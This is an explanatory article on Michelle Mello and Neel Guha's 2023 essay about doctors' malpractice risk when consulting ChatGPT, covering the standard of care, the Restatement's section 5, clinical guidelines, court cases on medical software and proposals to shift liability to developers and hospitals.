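# Michelle Mello and Neel Guha on ChatGPT and physicians' malpractice risk

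## The question the article asked and the law behind it

*ChatGPT and Physicians' Malpractice Risk* (2023) is a short opinion essay by Michelle Mello and Neel Guha on the legal risk doctors face when they consult AI chatbots. JAMA Health Forum, an American health policy journal, published it on May 18, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mello is a professor of law and of health policy at Stanford who has written more than 250 articles on medical liability, public health law and related subjects, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Michelle Mello*. Guha was then a Stanford law student and a doctoral candidate in computer science. This account relies on Stanford's summary of the essay and the opening passages Stanford reproduced.

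ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that writes answers to typed requests. Mello and Guha thought LLMs sharpened an old question in medical law: how can physicians adopt a promising technology without increasing their risk of a malpractice suit? Malpractice here means negligence by a physician that injures a patient. Mello and Guha wrote that lawyers often answer that physicians should use LLMs to augment their professional judgment, not replace it.

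Mello and Guha thought physicians might reasonably find this advice unhelpful. It rules out following a chatbot blindly, which no competent physician would do anyway, but doesn't explain how to "augment" a doctor's judgment in a way the doctor could defend in court. Suppose a doctor suspects a lung infection and asks ChatGPT what else might explain the symptoms, and it mentions a blood clot in the lung. The doctor may order a scan, which costs money and exposes the patient to radiation, or may judge the idea far-fetched and send the patient home. Either way, the doctor has used ChatGPT to augment their judgment, and a patient who came to harm could sue. The doctor needs to know what kind of checking, and how much, would satisfy a court. Mello and Guha noted that courts had given no guidance on this, so they looked for it in earlier decisions on clinical practice guidelines, the recommendations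 that medical societies publish on how to treat a given condition.

Mello thought that legal advice consisting mostly of warnings about AI liability could make clients too cautious and keep them from tools that would help patients. In a later interview, Stanford FSI's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, she described presentation materials in which lawyers strongly warned their clients about this liability, though none told clients to avoid AI in medicine altogether.

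### How a chatbot produces an answer

Medicine used AI long before ChatGPT, mostly to classify or predict. In her slide presentation *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello gives the example of a program that judges whether a heart tracing suggests an abnormally thick heart muscle. Such a program answers one fixed question, and its developers can measure how often it is right. An LLM writes new text in response to whatever the user types, which makes it far more flexible and much harder to test.

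Developers train an LLM to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each round of predictions, they adjust the model's internal numbers to improve the next ones. They then train it further on sample answers and ratings of its replies until it answers questions usefully. When a doctor types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

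That basic loop does not check the answer against a record of facts. When many texts cover a subject well, the most likely wording is usually also true. On a rare drug interaction, or the exact title of a journal article, the model may have little information to draw on and can produce a fluent but false statement, called a hallucination. Many newer products search for documents before they answer, which gives the model better material, but it can still misreport what it finds.

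A false answer reads just as smoothly as a true one, so a doctor can't recognize it by its style. Harvey Castro, an emergency physician who has written a book on ChatGPT in health care, told MDedge, a medical news site, that a response is sometimes half true and half false. A doctor is probably more likely to miss that kind of error than an answer that is entirely wrong. Stanford's summary of the 2023 essay describes chatbots' medical advice as not yet highly accurate.

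### What an injured patient must prove

American malpractice law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. Its details vary from state to state, but its core varies less. Mello's slides list four things a patient must prove: duty, breach, injury and factual causation. A model instruction for Massachusetts juries, *Medical Malpractice* (2025), covers the same elements in plain language and requires the patient to show that each is more likely true than not.

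Duty comes from the relationship between doctor and patient. Mentioning a symptom to a doctor at a neighborhood gathering does not create that relationship, but a radiologist who reads a patient's X-ray has a duty even if the two never meet. A physician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires in the circumstances. Jurors apply the standard that existed at the time of treatment and consider what the doctor knew or should have known then. A bad outcome alone is not evidence of negligence, and a doctor may choose among courses of action that meet the standard. For causation, jurors ask whether the same harm would have happened without the negligence, which need not be the only cause or even the main one.

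Suppose a woman shows her family doctor a lump in her breast. The doctor takes it for a cyst and orders no imaging, and ten months later another doctor finds a cancer that has spread. The first doctor owed her a duty of care, and breached it if a family doctor who met the standard of care would have ordered imaging. Her injury is the spread of the disease and the harsher treatment it now requires. Causation may be the hardest part. If the cancer had already spread by the first visit, and earlier diagnosis would not have changed her treatment or prospects, her claim fails under the ordinary test even if the doctor was careless.

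If the doctor had described the lump to ChatGPT and been told it was probably a cyst, the patient would still have to prove the same four things. The argument over breach would change, because the jury would have to decide whether a doctor meeting the standard would have relied on that answer and skipped the imaging.

Under the Massachusetts *Medical Malpractice* instruction, jurors must take the standard of care from the medical experts who testify, not from their own sense of good medicine, and they may not look things up on the internet. An expert who says only "I would have done it differently" has not proved a breach, because that does not show what the average qualified doctor would have done. The expert need not practice in the same state or specialty, but must know the standard that applied. When experts for the two sides disagree, the jury decides between them. Causation also requires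 expert evidence.

California has much the same rule. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025) quotes a state appeals court that generally requires expert testimony on the standard of care, its breach and causation. The court allowed a narrow exception for matters of common knowledge, such as a sponge left inside a patient after surgery. A doctor's reliance on a chatbot is unlikely to qualify, so a lawsuit over it would depend heavily on expert testimony about reasonable use.

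Patients would face further obstacles in a case about AI. Mello points out that nobody can easily see how a model reached its output, which makes it hard to prove that a clinician was unreasonable to accept or reject it. Mello also questions how to establish causation when doctors with an AI tool do better than doctors without one, since it is unclear whether the right comparison is a world in which the patient escaped injury.

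### From usual practice to competent practice

An expert can describe the standard of care as what doctors usually do or as what they ought to do. For most of the twentieth century, legal scholars took the law to be the older custom standard, which measures a physician against what others in the specialty usually do.

Few other defendants enjoyed this privilege. In an ordinary negligence case, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. The classic authority is a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two main reasons courts treated doctors differently. Courts doubted that lay jurors could judge medical methods, and they trusted doctors to put patients' interests ahead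 of their own income.

Peters, a law professor who advised the drafters of the new standard and strongly supports it, finds both reasons weak. On the first, studies that compared verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers found that patients won only about half of the trials the reviewers thought they should win. Doctors also won most of the cases rated as toss-ups, so any bias among jurors favors the doctor. On the second, many doctors now have financial interests that conflict with those of their patients. Physicians who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility, for example, order lab tests or X-rays far more often than other physicians.

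Custom can also lag well behind the evidence. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strictly controlling blood sugar reduces diabetes complications, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. A standard based on custom protects a doctor who follows an outdated habit colleagues share. It also leaves a doctor who adopts a sound new method early open to liability, which matters for anyone who began using a chatbot in 2023, ahead of most of the profession.

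Courts had been moving away from custom for decades. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) recounts the case that reformers cite most, Helling v. Carey, which Washington State's supreme court decided in 1974. A 32-year-old woman went blind from glaucoma after her eye doctors did not screen her for it. Eye doctors did not routinely screen patients under 40 because the risk at that age was about one in 25,000. The court found negligence anyway. Few courts have wanted to go that far, and the drafters of the new standard called the decision anomalous.

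Other states took a milder course, asking what a reasonable physician would have done. According to Peters, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more had endorsed a reasonable-physician test, together about forty percent of the states. Even where custom was officially the rule, trial judges often let experts testify that care was "acceptable" or "appropriate" without asking how common it was. Experts rarely know what share of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did.

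The labels for the two standards overlap. Mello's slides define the custom standard as the care that a reasonable practitioner in the specialty would provide, which is close to the wording Peters treats as a departure from custom. Courts also mix the two, and Peters considers it virtually impossible to count exactly how many states follow each.

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practicing lawyers, approved its first separate volume on medical malpractice, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Medical Malpractice. The Institute's *Torts* (2024) lists Nora Freeman Engstrom, Michael Green and Mark Hall as the three lead drafters. Section 5 sets the standard at the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances, including the patient's condition, the resources available to the provider, and the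 state of medical knowledge and the treatment options at the time. According to *Regarded as Competent*, a paper on section 5, the drafters presented the state of medical knowledge as one of two safeguards against the shortcomings of custom.

Under section 5, common practice is evidence of the standard of care but can itself fall short of it. According to the official commentary, it should be "no defense" that many others give similarly deficient care when prevailing practice is below what professionals themselves regard as competent. (Mello attributes that sentence to section 5(a) in her slides, but Peters traces it to comment c, which accompanies the section.) The drafters first proposed treating custom as presumptively correct. Lawyers on the patients' side objected fiercely, and in January 2024 the institute's council settled on a compromise under which prevailing practices are "usually"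 competent.

The change is smaller than it may sound, because doctors' opinion of what is competent still sets the standard, and jurors do not replace it with their own. Daniel Aaron, a physician and lawyer who has written about the new volume, said in Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025) that a doctor who does what every other doctor does would still be very unlikely to lose a malpractice case. Liability becomes more likely when a group of doctors already considers the practice unreasonable.

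### Whether the new standard binds anyone

The American Law Institute (2025) describes its Restatements as addressed mainly to courts and written in the language of a judge announcing a rule. They set out the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. Restatements are not statutes, and each state's courts decide whether to follow one, often a single section at a time. In a typical case, Iowa's highest court adopted a newer Restatement's definition of "probable cause" in disputes over wills, replacing one it had taken from an older Restatement in 1950 (American Law Institute, *Iowa and South Dakota Supreme Courts Adopt Restatement Sections*, 2026).

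Courts have been slow to use section 5. As of March 2025, there was no known reported court opinion examining the new volume, according to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog. A year later, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quoted the section 5 definition in a dissent at the US Supreme Court, according to the American Law Institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026). That case concerned free speech and a Colorado ban on conversion therapy for minors, and it does not require any state to change its malpractice law. Aaron and three co-authors cautioned in JAMA that many courts will continue, at least for now, to rely heavily on prevailing practice (abstract in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025).

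A doctor's legal position therefore depends partly on the state. Under a strict custom standard, an expert in a case from May 2023 would have had to say how specialists usually used ChatGPT, when hardly any usual practice existed. Under section 5, the expert could say whether fellow specialists would consider the doctor's use of ChatGPT, and the checks the doctor made, competent, even if few of them worked that way. Section 5 could later be worse for doctors than a custom standard. If most of a specialty came to accept chatbot answers unchecked, a custom standard would protect them, but section 5 would let a patient's expert testify that the profession still considers this incompetent.

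## Mello and Guha's answer and the precautions they advise

Mello and Guha based their answer on how the law had treated clinical practice guidelines. Because reputable guidelines represented evidence-based practice, courts and some state legislatures let doctors use the fact that they had followed one as evidence in their defense. Some courts also let patients use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence of negligence. The key issue was whether the guideline applied to the particular patient and situation. Expert witnesses testified on how reliable the guideline was and whether a reasonable physician would have followed it.

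Long before ChatGPT, Mello explained in *Of Swords and Shields* (2001) that a guideline is an out-of-court statement, which the hearsay rule normally keeps from a jury. Lawyers usually get around the rule through an exception for learned treatises, which professionals write for one another under peer review and with their reputations at stake. Most courts that admitted a guideline treated it as one piece of evidence among others. But when the patient offered the guideline, many courts presumed that it set the standard of care and left the doctor to show that it did not fit the case.

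Even when there was a guideline, an expert still had to testify that qualified and disinterested people had written it, that it was up to date, that it covered the patient, and that the doctor had followed it or had a good reason not to. The most reliable study Mello found, from 1995, reviewed 259 malpractice insurance claims. Guidelines played a part in only 17, counting against the doctor in 12 and for the doctor in four. The sample is small, but it should worry any doctor who expects a saved chatbot answer to work mainly as a defense.

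In 2001, Mello concluded that courts should restrict both uses. She argued that doctors' compliance with most guidelines was too low for guidelines to stand in for customary practice, and that letting only doctors use them would be unfair to patients. The 2023 comparison therefore relies on a practice that Mello had criticized. It still works as a prediction of what courts might do with chatbots, whether or not they should do it.

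The law has since become more favorable to guidelines. Under a subsection of the new Restatement, an authoritative guideline can be prima facie evidence that a doctor met the standard of care, meaning it is sufficient unless the other side rebuts it. Stewart and Peck (2025) object to this as a novel rule in *A Bridge Too Far*. Hall (2026), one of the Restatement's lead drafters, supports it in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*. A chatbot's answer would hardly count as an authoritative guideline, though it might lead a doctor to one.

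In 2023, Mello and Guha advised physicians to use chatbots only to supplement more traditional forms of guidance, given chatbots' limited accuracy. This is more useful than telling doctors to "augment" their judgment, because it implies that they should base decisions on something an expert could defend without mentioning the chatbot, such as a guideline or a drug label. Mello later told Pearl, in *Medical malpractice in the age of AI*, that doctors who combine a chatbot's output with other information, and don't act "like a robot", would probably have a fairly strong defense against most claims.

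### Where the comparison is weak

A chatbot's answer lacks most of what made guidelines useful in court, though Stanford's summary of the essay doesn't mention this. A guideline has fixed wording, a date and a named sponsor whose methods and finances a lawyer can examine. ChatGPT's answer depends on how the doctor words the question and may differ the next time, and the company may have replaced the model by the time of a trial. No professional wrote the answer for colleagues and no peers reviewed it, so it would probably fail the learned-treatise test. A judge seems more likely to admit the conversation as a record of what the doctor knew and did than as an authority on good care.

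Mello complained in 2001 that guidelines can only describe how to treat a hypothetical patient. ChatGPT has an advantage here because a doctor can give it the actual patient's age, weight and test results. But it has only what the doctor types, so an expert might now ask whether the doctor described the patient fully, rather than whether the guideline covered the patient.

Another case in Mello's 2001 article, Wickline v. California, may be a closer match. California's Medicaid program refused to pay for a longer hospital stay after a woman's surgery. Her doctors discharged her, and she later lost a leg. The appeals court warned that physicians who go along with a payer's limits against their own medical judgment remain responsible for the patient. The doctors were not defendants, so the warning did not decide the case, but a judge could plausibly say much the same to a doctor who deferred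 to a chatbot.

### One dose question, four outcomes

Suppose a doctor is treating a woman with a blood clot in her leg and badly failing kidneys. The drug she needs leaves the body through the kidneys, and its label specifies one injection a day for patients like her instead of the usual two. The doctor asks ChatGPT for the dose.

If ChatGPT answers "one" and the doctor follows it, the patient may still be harmed, perhaps because the clot travels to her lungs. Her lawyer would have to find an expert willing to say that a competent doctor would have given more. The label supports the doctor's choice, so the claim would probably fail regardless of ChatGPT's role.

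If ChatGPT answers "two" and the doctor follows it, the patient may have a serious bleed. An expert witness would say that two injections were too many for her kidneys. The lawyers would ask the expert whether a competent doctor would have relied on a chatbot for this dose without checking the label, and whether the doctor had mentioned the patient's kidneys in the question. A doctor who used ChatGPT only as a supplement would have caught the mistake. The patient would still have to prove that the lower dose would have prevented the bleed.

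If ChatGPT correctly answers "one" but the doctor, who is used to giving two, ignores it, the expert would have to say whether anything about this patient justified exceeding the label. If nothing did, the doctor is in a worse position than one who never asked, because the conversation is evidence that the doctor had been given the right answer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported research suggesting that doctors in this position are more likely to lose.

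Finally, ChatGPT may answer "two" and the doctor may check the label and give one, which is good care. But if the clot spreads, the patient's lawyer could show the jury that the doctor gave half of what the AI recommended. The expert would then have to say whether the doctor had a sound reason to reject the advice. A note written at the time, citing the label, would mostly settle that question.

A dose is an easy example because the doctor can check it against the drug's label in a minute. There is often no similar reference for a suggested diagnosis, and in those cases experts could reasonably disagree about how much checking was enough.

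### What courts had decided about medical software

In January 2024, Mello and Guha published a larger study, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, in the New England Journal of Medicine. Few cases about AI had reached a judicial decision, so they included cases about ordinary software and cases from outside medicine. They reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injuries. Their 2024 policy brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, sorts the medical cases into three groups.

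One group concerns software that manages care or resources. In Lowe v. Cerner, a confusing screen in a drug-management program led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Because such software does administrative work, patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. Another group concerns software inside devices. In Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic, someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The third group concerns software that clinicians consult when making decisions about care, and a doctor's use of ChatGPT would most naturally belong here. Patients in these cases sue the developer for bad design, the physician for relying on a bad recommendation, or both.

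Mello and Guha identified three trends. Patients struggle to sustain a claim when they can't identify a specific design defect, because showing that the software made an error isn't enough. Algorithms work better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. Courts also don't appear to distinguish AI from traditional software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering screen could apply to a language model.

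This evidence is a better guide to how judges reason than to how often software hurts people or leads to lawsuits. Mello's 2001 article cites an estimate that published opinions represent less than one percent of malpractice suits, so a search of decisions would miss most disputes. Mello also told Pearl that there was no public record of litigation over generative AI.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

Mello and Guha's main example involving software that doctors consult is a death in Alabama. The facts here come from the Alabama Supreme Court's ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* on May 26, 2023, eight days after the essay on ChatGPT appeared.

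Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic, which used a heart-screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal.

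Sampson's ultrasound measurements, which covered only the heart's main pumping chamber, came back normal. Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died. Saylor had personally read the heart tracing as normal, but the family's cardiology expert said its quality was so poor that he would have asked for another. At a follow-up visit in September, according to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, but told him he was otherwise healthy. He collapsed and died on October 5. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

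His widow sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise for negligence, and the clinic and HeartWise for fraud. A trial judge ended the whole case in 2022 without a trial, but the Supreme Court revived part of it. It sent the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic back to the lower court because those defendants had never asked the judge to rule on them. It also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was evidence that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go, but not the one against the clinic.

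The negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons. HeartWise's agreement with the clinic left final decisions about patients to the clinic. The widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and had no evidence that it did. The mistakes she did allege were in medical care, and such mistakes fall under a malpractice statute that she conceded did not cover HeartWise.

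Mello and Guha's policy brief says that the software wrongly classified Sampson as normal, and that the case could go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinized its output or reached the right answer themselves. But the court did not decide whether that allegation had merit. It revived the claim on procedural grounds and saw no evidence that the software had made an error. Journalists still cite the case as a win for the developer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says HeartWise escaped liability because of the licensing agreement and leaves out the revived fraud claim. The case is weak authority on both a doctor's duty to check software and a developer's protection from suit.

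The testimony of Joseph Salloum, the family's own expert cardiologist, is more useful. He said Isaac Health should never have put a 29-year-old through HeartWise, which was built to screen people in their fifties, but that he was not criticizing the program itself. Experts had also asked whether guidelines fitted the patient, and a doctor can ask the same about a chatbot before typing anything into it.

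### Estimating the risk of a particular use

Because case law offered little guidance, Mello and Guha also devised a way to estimate a tool's legal risk. They ask how likely errors are and of what kind, how likely someone is to catch an error before it reaches the patient, how much harm it could do, and how likely an injured patient would be to win compensation. In her slides, Mello counts a clinician's failure to follow correct output as an error. She says the chance of catching an error depends partly on how much time there is, and the chance of compensation depends partly on how severe the injury is, how easily the patient can prove negligence, and whether the case would attract a lawyer.

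Suppose a doctor asks ChatGPT to rewrite a leaflet about sprained ankles in plainer language. The model might drop a sentence, but the doctor has time to compare the two versions. The likely harm is a slower recovery, and few lawyers would take the case. Reading the leaflet through before handing it out is probably enough of a precaution.

An emergency doctor might instead ask ChatGPT how much sedative to give a toddler having a seizure. A misplaced decimal point could multiply the dose by ten, and the doctor may have only seconds to notice. The child could stop breathing. A lawyer would see a severe injury to a small child and a dose that any expert could check against a standard reference. The doctor should go straight to that reference, since ChatGPT seems unlikely to add anything.

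The chance of having to pay compensation for an injury is different from the danger to patients. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Who’s at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello and Guha discussed why a poor model that nobody can explain is probably less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand. Lawyers would struggle to prove that the poor model caused the harm. A hospital that cared only about lawsuits might therefore choose the worse tool.

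### Records, automation bias and what to tell patients

At the same talk, in March 2024, Mello advised hospitals to document exactly which version of a model they were using. In slides from 2025 or later, she also advised recording the inputs, the outputs and the reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. For a chatbot, this means saving the doctor's exact question, because the same question may produce a different answer two years later. Records can also hurt a doctor, as a record of the ignored dose warning would. Few doctors will have time to log every query, so it makes sense to start with the uses that could do the most harm.

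Mello also tells clinicians to acknowledge and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), researchers have documented it in aviation, nuclear operations and medicine, and time pressure makes it worse. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it can lead to a wrong diagnosis when a doctor fixes on the model's first suggestion, stops looking too early and overlooks a detail that doesn't fit. The slides give no method for resisting it. A doctor could write down a diagnosis before asking the chatbot for one, which would also create a record of independent judgment.

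Whether doctors should tell patients that they used AI is a harder question. Doctors don't usually mention the reference summaries they consult or the software that reads heart tracings. But Mello, Char and Xu (2025) point out in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that informed consent law requires doctors to disclose whatever would be material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Mello warned in March 2024 that patients who feel uninformed can add a claim for breach of informed consent to a malpractice suit.

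Mello and her co-authors base disclosure of AI use on how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient could act on the information, such as by opting out. Depending on the answers, the clinician asks permission, simply tells the patient, or does neither. They don't recommend disclosing every use, which would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to a summary in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Patients can easily refuse an AI scribe, a program that listens to a visit and drafts the notes, and Mello's slides include a sample consent form for one. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a dose and then confirms it on the label probably needn't tell the patient, since little risk remains and the patient has nothing to decide. The case for disclosure is stronger if the chatbot's answer is a main reason for recommending surgery.

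### The risk of too much caution

These precautions take time, and a doctor could reasonably decide that avoiding AI altogether is safest. But Mello has warned that fear of liability can keep helpful tools from patients. In January 2024 she told Scope, a Stanford Medicine blog, that hospitals should ask whether their concern is proportionate to the risk.

Mello and Guha went further in their February 2024 brief. Older decision-support software had helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims, they wrote, so a failure to adopt new tools could eventually look like "a harmful decision". They did not say that such a failure was already negligent. To prove negligence, a patient would need an expert to testify that the standard of care required the tool and that using it would probably have prevented the injury. An expert would have struggled to say either about ChatGPT in May 2023,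 when Mello and Guha advised treating it only as a supplement.

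## Other views on who should carry the risk

Mello and Guha looked for a way doctors could use chatbots and defend that use in court. Other lawyers writing in mid-2023 saw mostly danger in relying on them. Since then, some researchers and the largest American physicians' group have argued that too much of the risk falls on doctors.

### Reliance as a hazard in itself

Two legal scholars at Penn State, Duffourc and Gerke, gave a strict warning in *Generative AI in Health Care and Liability Risks for Physicians*, published in JAMA in July 2023. They emphasized that ChatGPT is a "black box" whose reasoning nobody can readily trace. A doctor may therefore have no independent way to tell whether its conclusion is right. Asking for sources may not help, because ChatGPT can invent convincing citations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not reviewed any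 generative AI system. Duffourc and Gerke concluded that the standard of care did not yet include using such systems to treat patients. A doctor who relied on one might be liable, depending on how medical experts interpreted the standard at trial.

They thought this could change if generative AI became commonplace in medicine, and especially if the FDA authorized it. Relying on it might then be a breach only when the doctor should have known the output was wrong. Suppose a chatbot recommends an antibiotic and the patient has a severe reaction. In 2023, the patient's expert could have testified that a competent doctor would not have relied on a chatbot at all. If relying on chatbots became normal, the expert would have to point to something that should have alerted the doctor, such as an allergy listed in the patient's chart.

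In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81 percent of physicians reported using AI in their work, roughly double the 2023 level, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. But the figure covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show that most doctors rely on chatbots when choosing a treatment. Under section 5 of the new Restatement, even widespread reliance would only be evidence of competent care.

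Matthew Chun, then a student fellow at a Harvard health law center, was more pessimistic. In *Who's Liable for Bad Medical Advice in the Age of ChatGPT?*, a blog post from June 2023, Chun thought courts were unlikely to find that reasonable professionals would rely on ChatGPT in place of their own judgment. Until models became more reliable, doctors were "highly likely" to be liable for bad advice they took from it. Chun passed on some experts' suggestion that doctors use it only for limited tasks, such as brainstorming, filling in forms and putting jargon into plain language. Chun also warned that ChatGPT did not then comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, so a doctor who typed in a patient's details could get into trouble even if the medical advice was perfect.

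Chun probably overstated the malpractice risk. Chun's post puts the burden on clinicians to show that their care was good enough, but the patient must prove that it was inadequate. Mello's reasons for reassurance include the small share of negligent injuries that lead to claims and the lack of much evidence so far of claims related to software.

The two sides give similar practical advice. Duffourc and Gerke say doctors can use generative AI to obtain information if they remain skeptical of anything they can't confirm independently, and Mello and Guha advise using chatbots only as a supplement. Mello and Guha could also reply that a doctor doesn't need to understand how ChatGPT arrived at a dose if the drug's label confirms it, though this reply is weaker for a suggested diagnosis.

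### The burden of knowing when to trust AI

All of this advice leaves the doctor to decide when to trust AI. In a March 2025 JAMA Health Forum article, *Calibrating AI Reliance*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers called that responsibility "an immense, almost superhuman, burden". Patil works at the University of Texas at Austin, Myers is a business school professor at Johns Hopkins, and Lu-Myers is a surgeon there.

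According to a 2025 article in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, health care organizations are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it, and they expect doctors to rely on it to reduce errors while holding doctors responsible for knowing when to override it. A doctor can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by dismissing good advice, and guarding against one of these mistakes makes the other more likely. Because doctors can't see why a system is right in one case and wrong in the next, they have to do extra work to check it, which can add to burnout. The article also cites research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than health care organizations, AI vendors or regulators when care involving AI went badly.

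In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, recommended that boards hold clinicians responsible for AI errors, according to Healthcare Brew's *Are doctors liable when AI makes a mistake?*. The recommendation is not binding. Mark McNabola, a malpractice lawyer, told Healthcare Brew that doctors don't always have enough time to check AI's suggestions because of staff shortages and pressure to see more patients.

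Patil and her co-authors mainly want health care organizations to take on more of the work of judging when to trust AI. An organization could give doctors checklists for evaluating AI output and let them practice with AI in simulations, where a mistake hurts nobody. It could also track what happens to patients and tell doctors where a tool tends to succeed or fail. Tracking would help because one doctor may see a tool fail only a few times a year, too few to notice a pattern that would be obvious across a whole hospital.

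Mello and Guha could answer that malpractice law requires only competent care, not superhuman judgment. Their method for estimating risk also lets doctors focus most of their checking on the uses that could do the most harm. There is little disagreement about the role of organizations. Mello tells hospitals to ask developers how closely the patients in the training data resemble the hospital's own, and what problems the developers would train users to look out for. A doctor in a small practice may have no one who can ask those questions or track the results.

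### Moving liability to developers and hospitals

The AMA has sought to limit physicians' liability for AI since at least November 2023, when it published principles on the subject. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the association, told Law360 that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm, and objected that the state boards' federation would make the physician solely liable. He told TechNation that the best-placed party will often be the developer, the vendor, or the organization that bought or installed the system. This is the strongest part of the AMA's case, because a developer can fix a faulty model and a hospital can test it or switch it off, but a doctor who sees its output while treating patients can do none of these things.

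The AMA set out its position in two documents in late 2026. The first, an issue brief released in October, divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA thinks it unfair to rely on doctors to protect patients from AI failures, because doctors don't control much of how AI is built or installed. In the brief, the AMA also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms under which one party agrees to pay the other's losses from certain claims (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It is presumably objecting to clauses that make doctors or hospitals cover the vendor's losses.

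In November the AMA went further and called for legislation. Bettelheim reports that it wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that result. The AMA is concerned about cases in which a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor cannot verify the information it used.

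In *Medical malpractice liability in large language model artificial intelligence* (2024), David Shumway, a physician, and Hayes Hartman, a lawyer, had recommended that physicians and LLM developers share liability. They also wanted the FDA to have a duty to enforce transparency about how the algorithms work, and recommended rigorous testing and reliance on peer-reviewed data when clinicians use LLMs. Their reform was milder than the AMA's November proposal, which could free a doctor from liability altogether when its conditions applied, because a doctor who carelessly followed a bad answer could still owe the patient compensation.

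Protecting doctors from liability could leave some patients with nobody they can successfully sue. Mello's slides list the obstacles to a claim against a developer. It isn't clear that a developer owes patients a duty when a clinician makes the final decision, or that courts will treat AI as a "product" covered by product liability law. Patients may also struggle to show that a safer design was available. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a developer could pay damages, but the patient would still have to win the case first. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, is more hopeful. He told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies bear responsibility for what their systems do. If he is right, fewer patients may be left without compensation, but a legislature that protected doctors first would be relying on courts to continue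 in that direction.

The November policy would also do little to help the doctor in Mello and Guha's essay. No hospital required that doctor to use ChatGPT, and using a general chatbot "as intended" is hard to define. If the intended use includes checking the answer, a court would still have to decide whether the doctor had checked it well enough.

### What a hospital can bargain for

Mello has focused on what health care providers can get by contract, without new laws. In January 2024 she told Scope that providers should push back on developers' disclaimers and seek indemnification clauses that make developers pay for errors in their models. In her later slides, she tells hospitals to "take advantage of the buyer's market" and also bargain for adequate developer insurance and help monitoring the tool.

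The slides describe a fictional hospital whose AI tool fails to warn a nurse that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient dies. If his family sued the hospital and won, an indemnification clause could require the developer to reimburse it. A start-up with no money couldn't pay, so the developer's insurance matters. The hospital would also want the contract to say that the disclaimers in the developer's standard terms don't apply, since they could otherwise conflict with the indemnification clause.

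This approach has an advantage over the AMA's shield because the patient can still sue the hospital, and the hospital and developer work out who pays. But it depends on how much the developer wants the sale. A clause that protects the hospital also may not protect its doctors, who would need to check. Some clinicians think developers should offer better terms without being pressed. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (June 2026), an opinion piece, warns AI companies that they lose clinicians' trust when their terms put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's license.

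### The doctor who clicks "accept"

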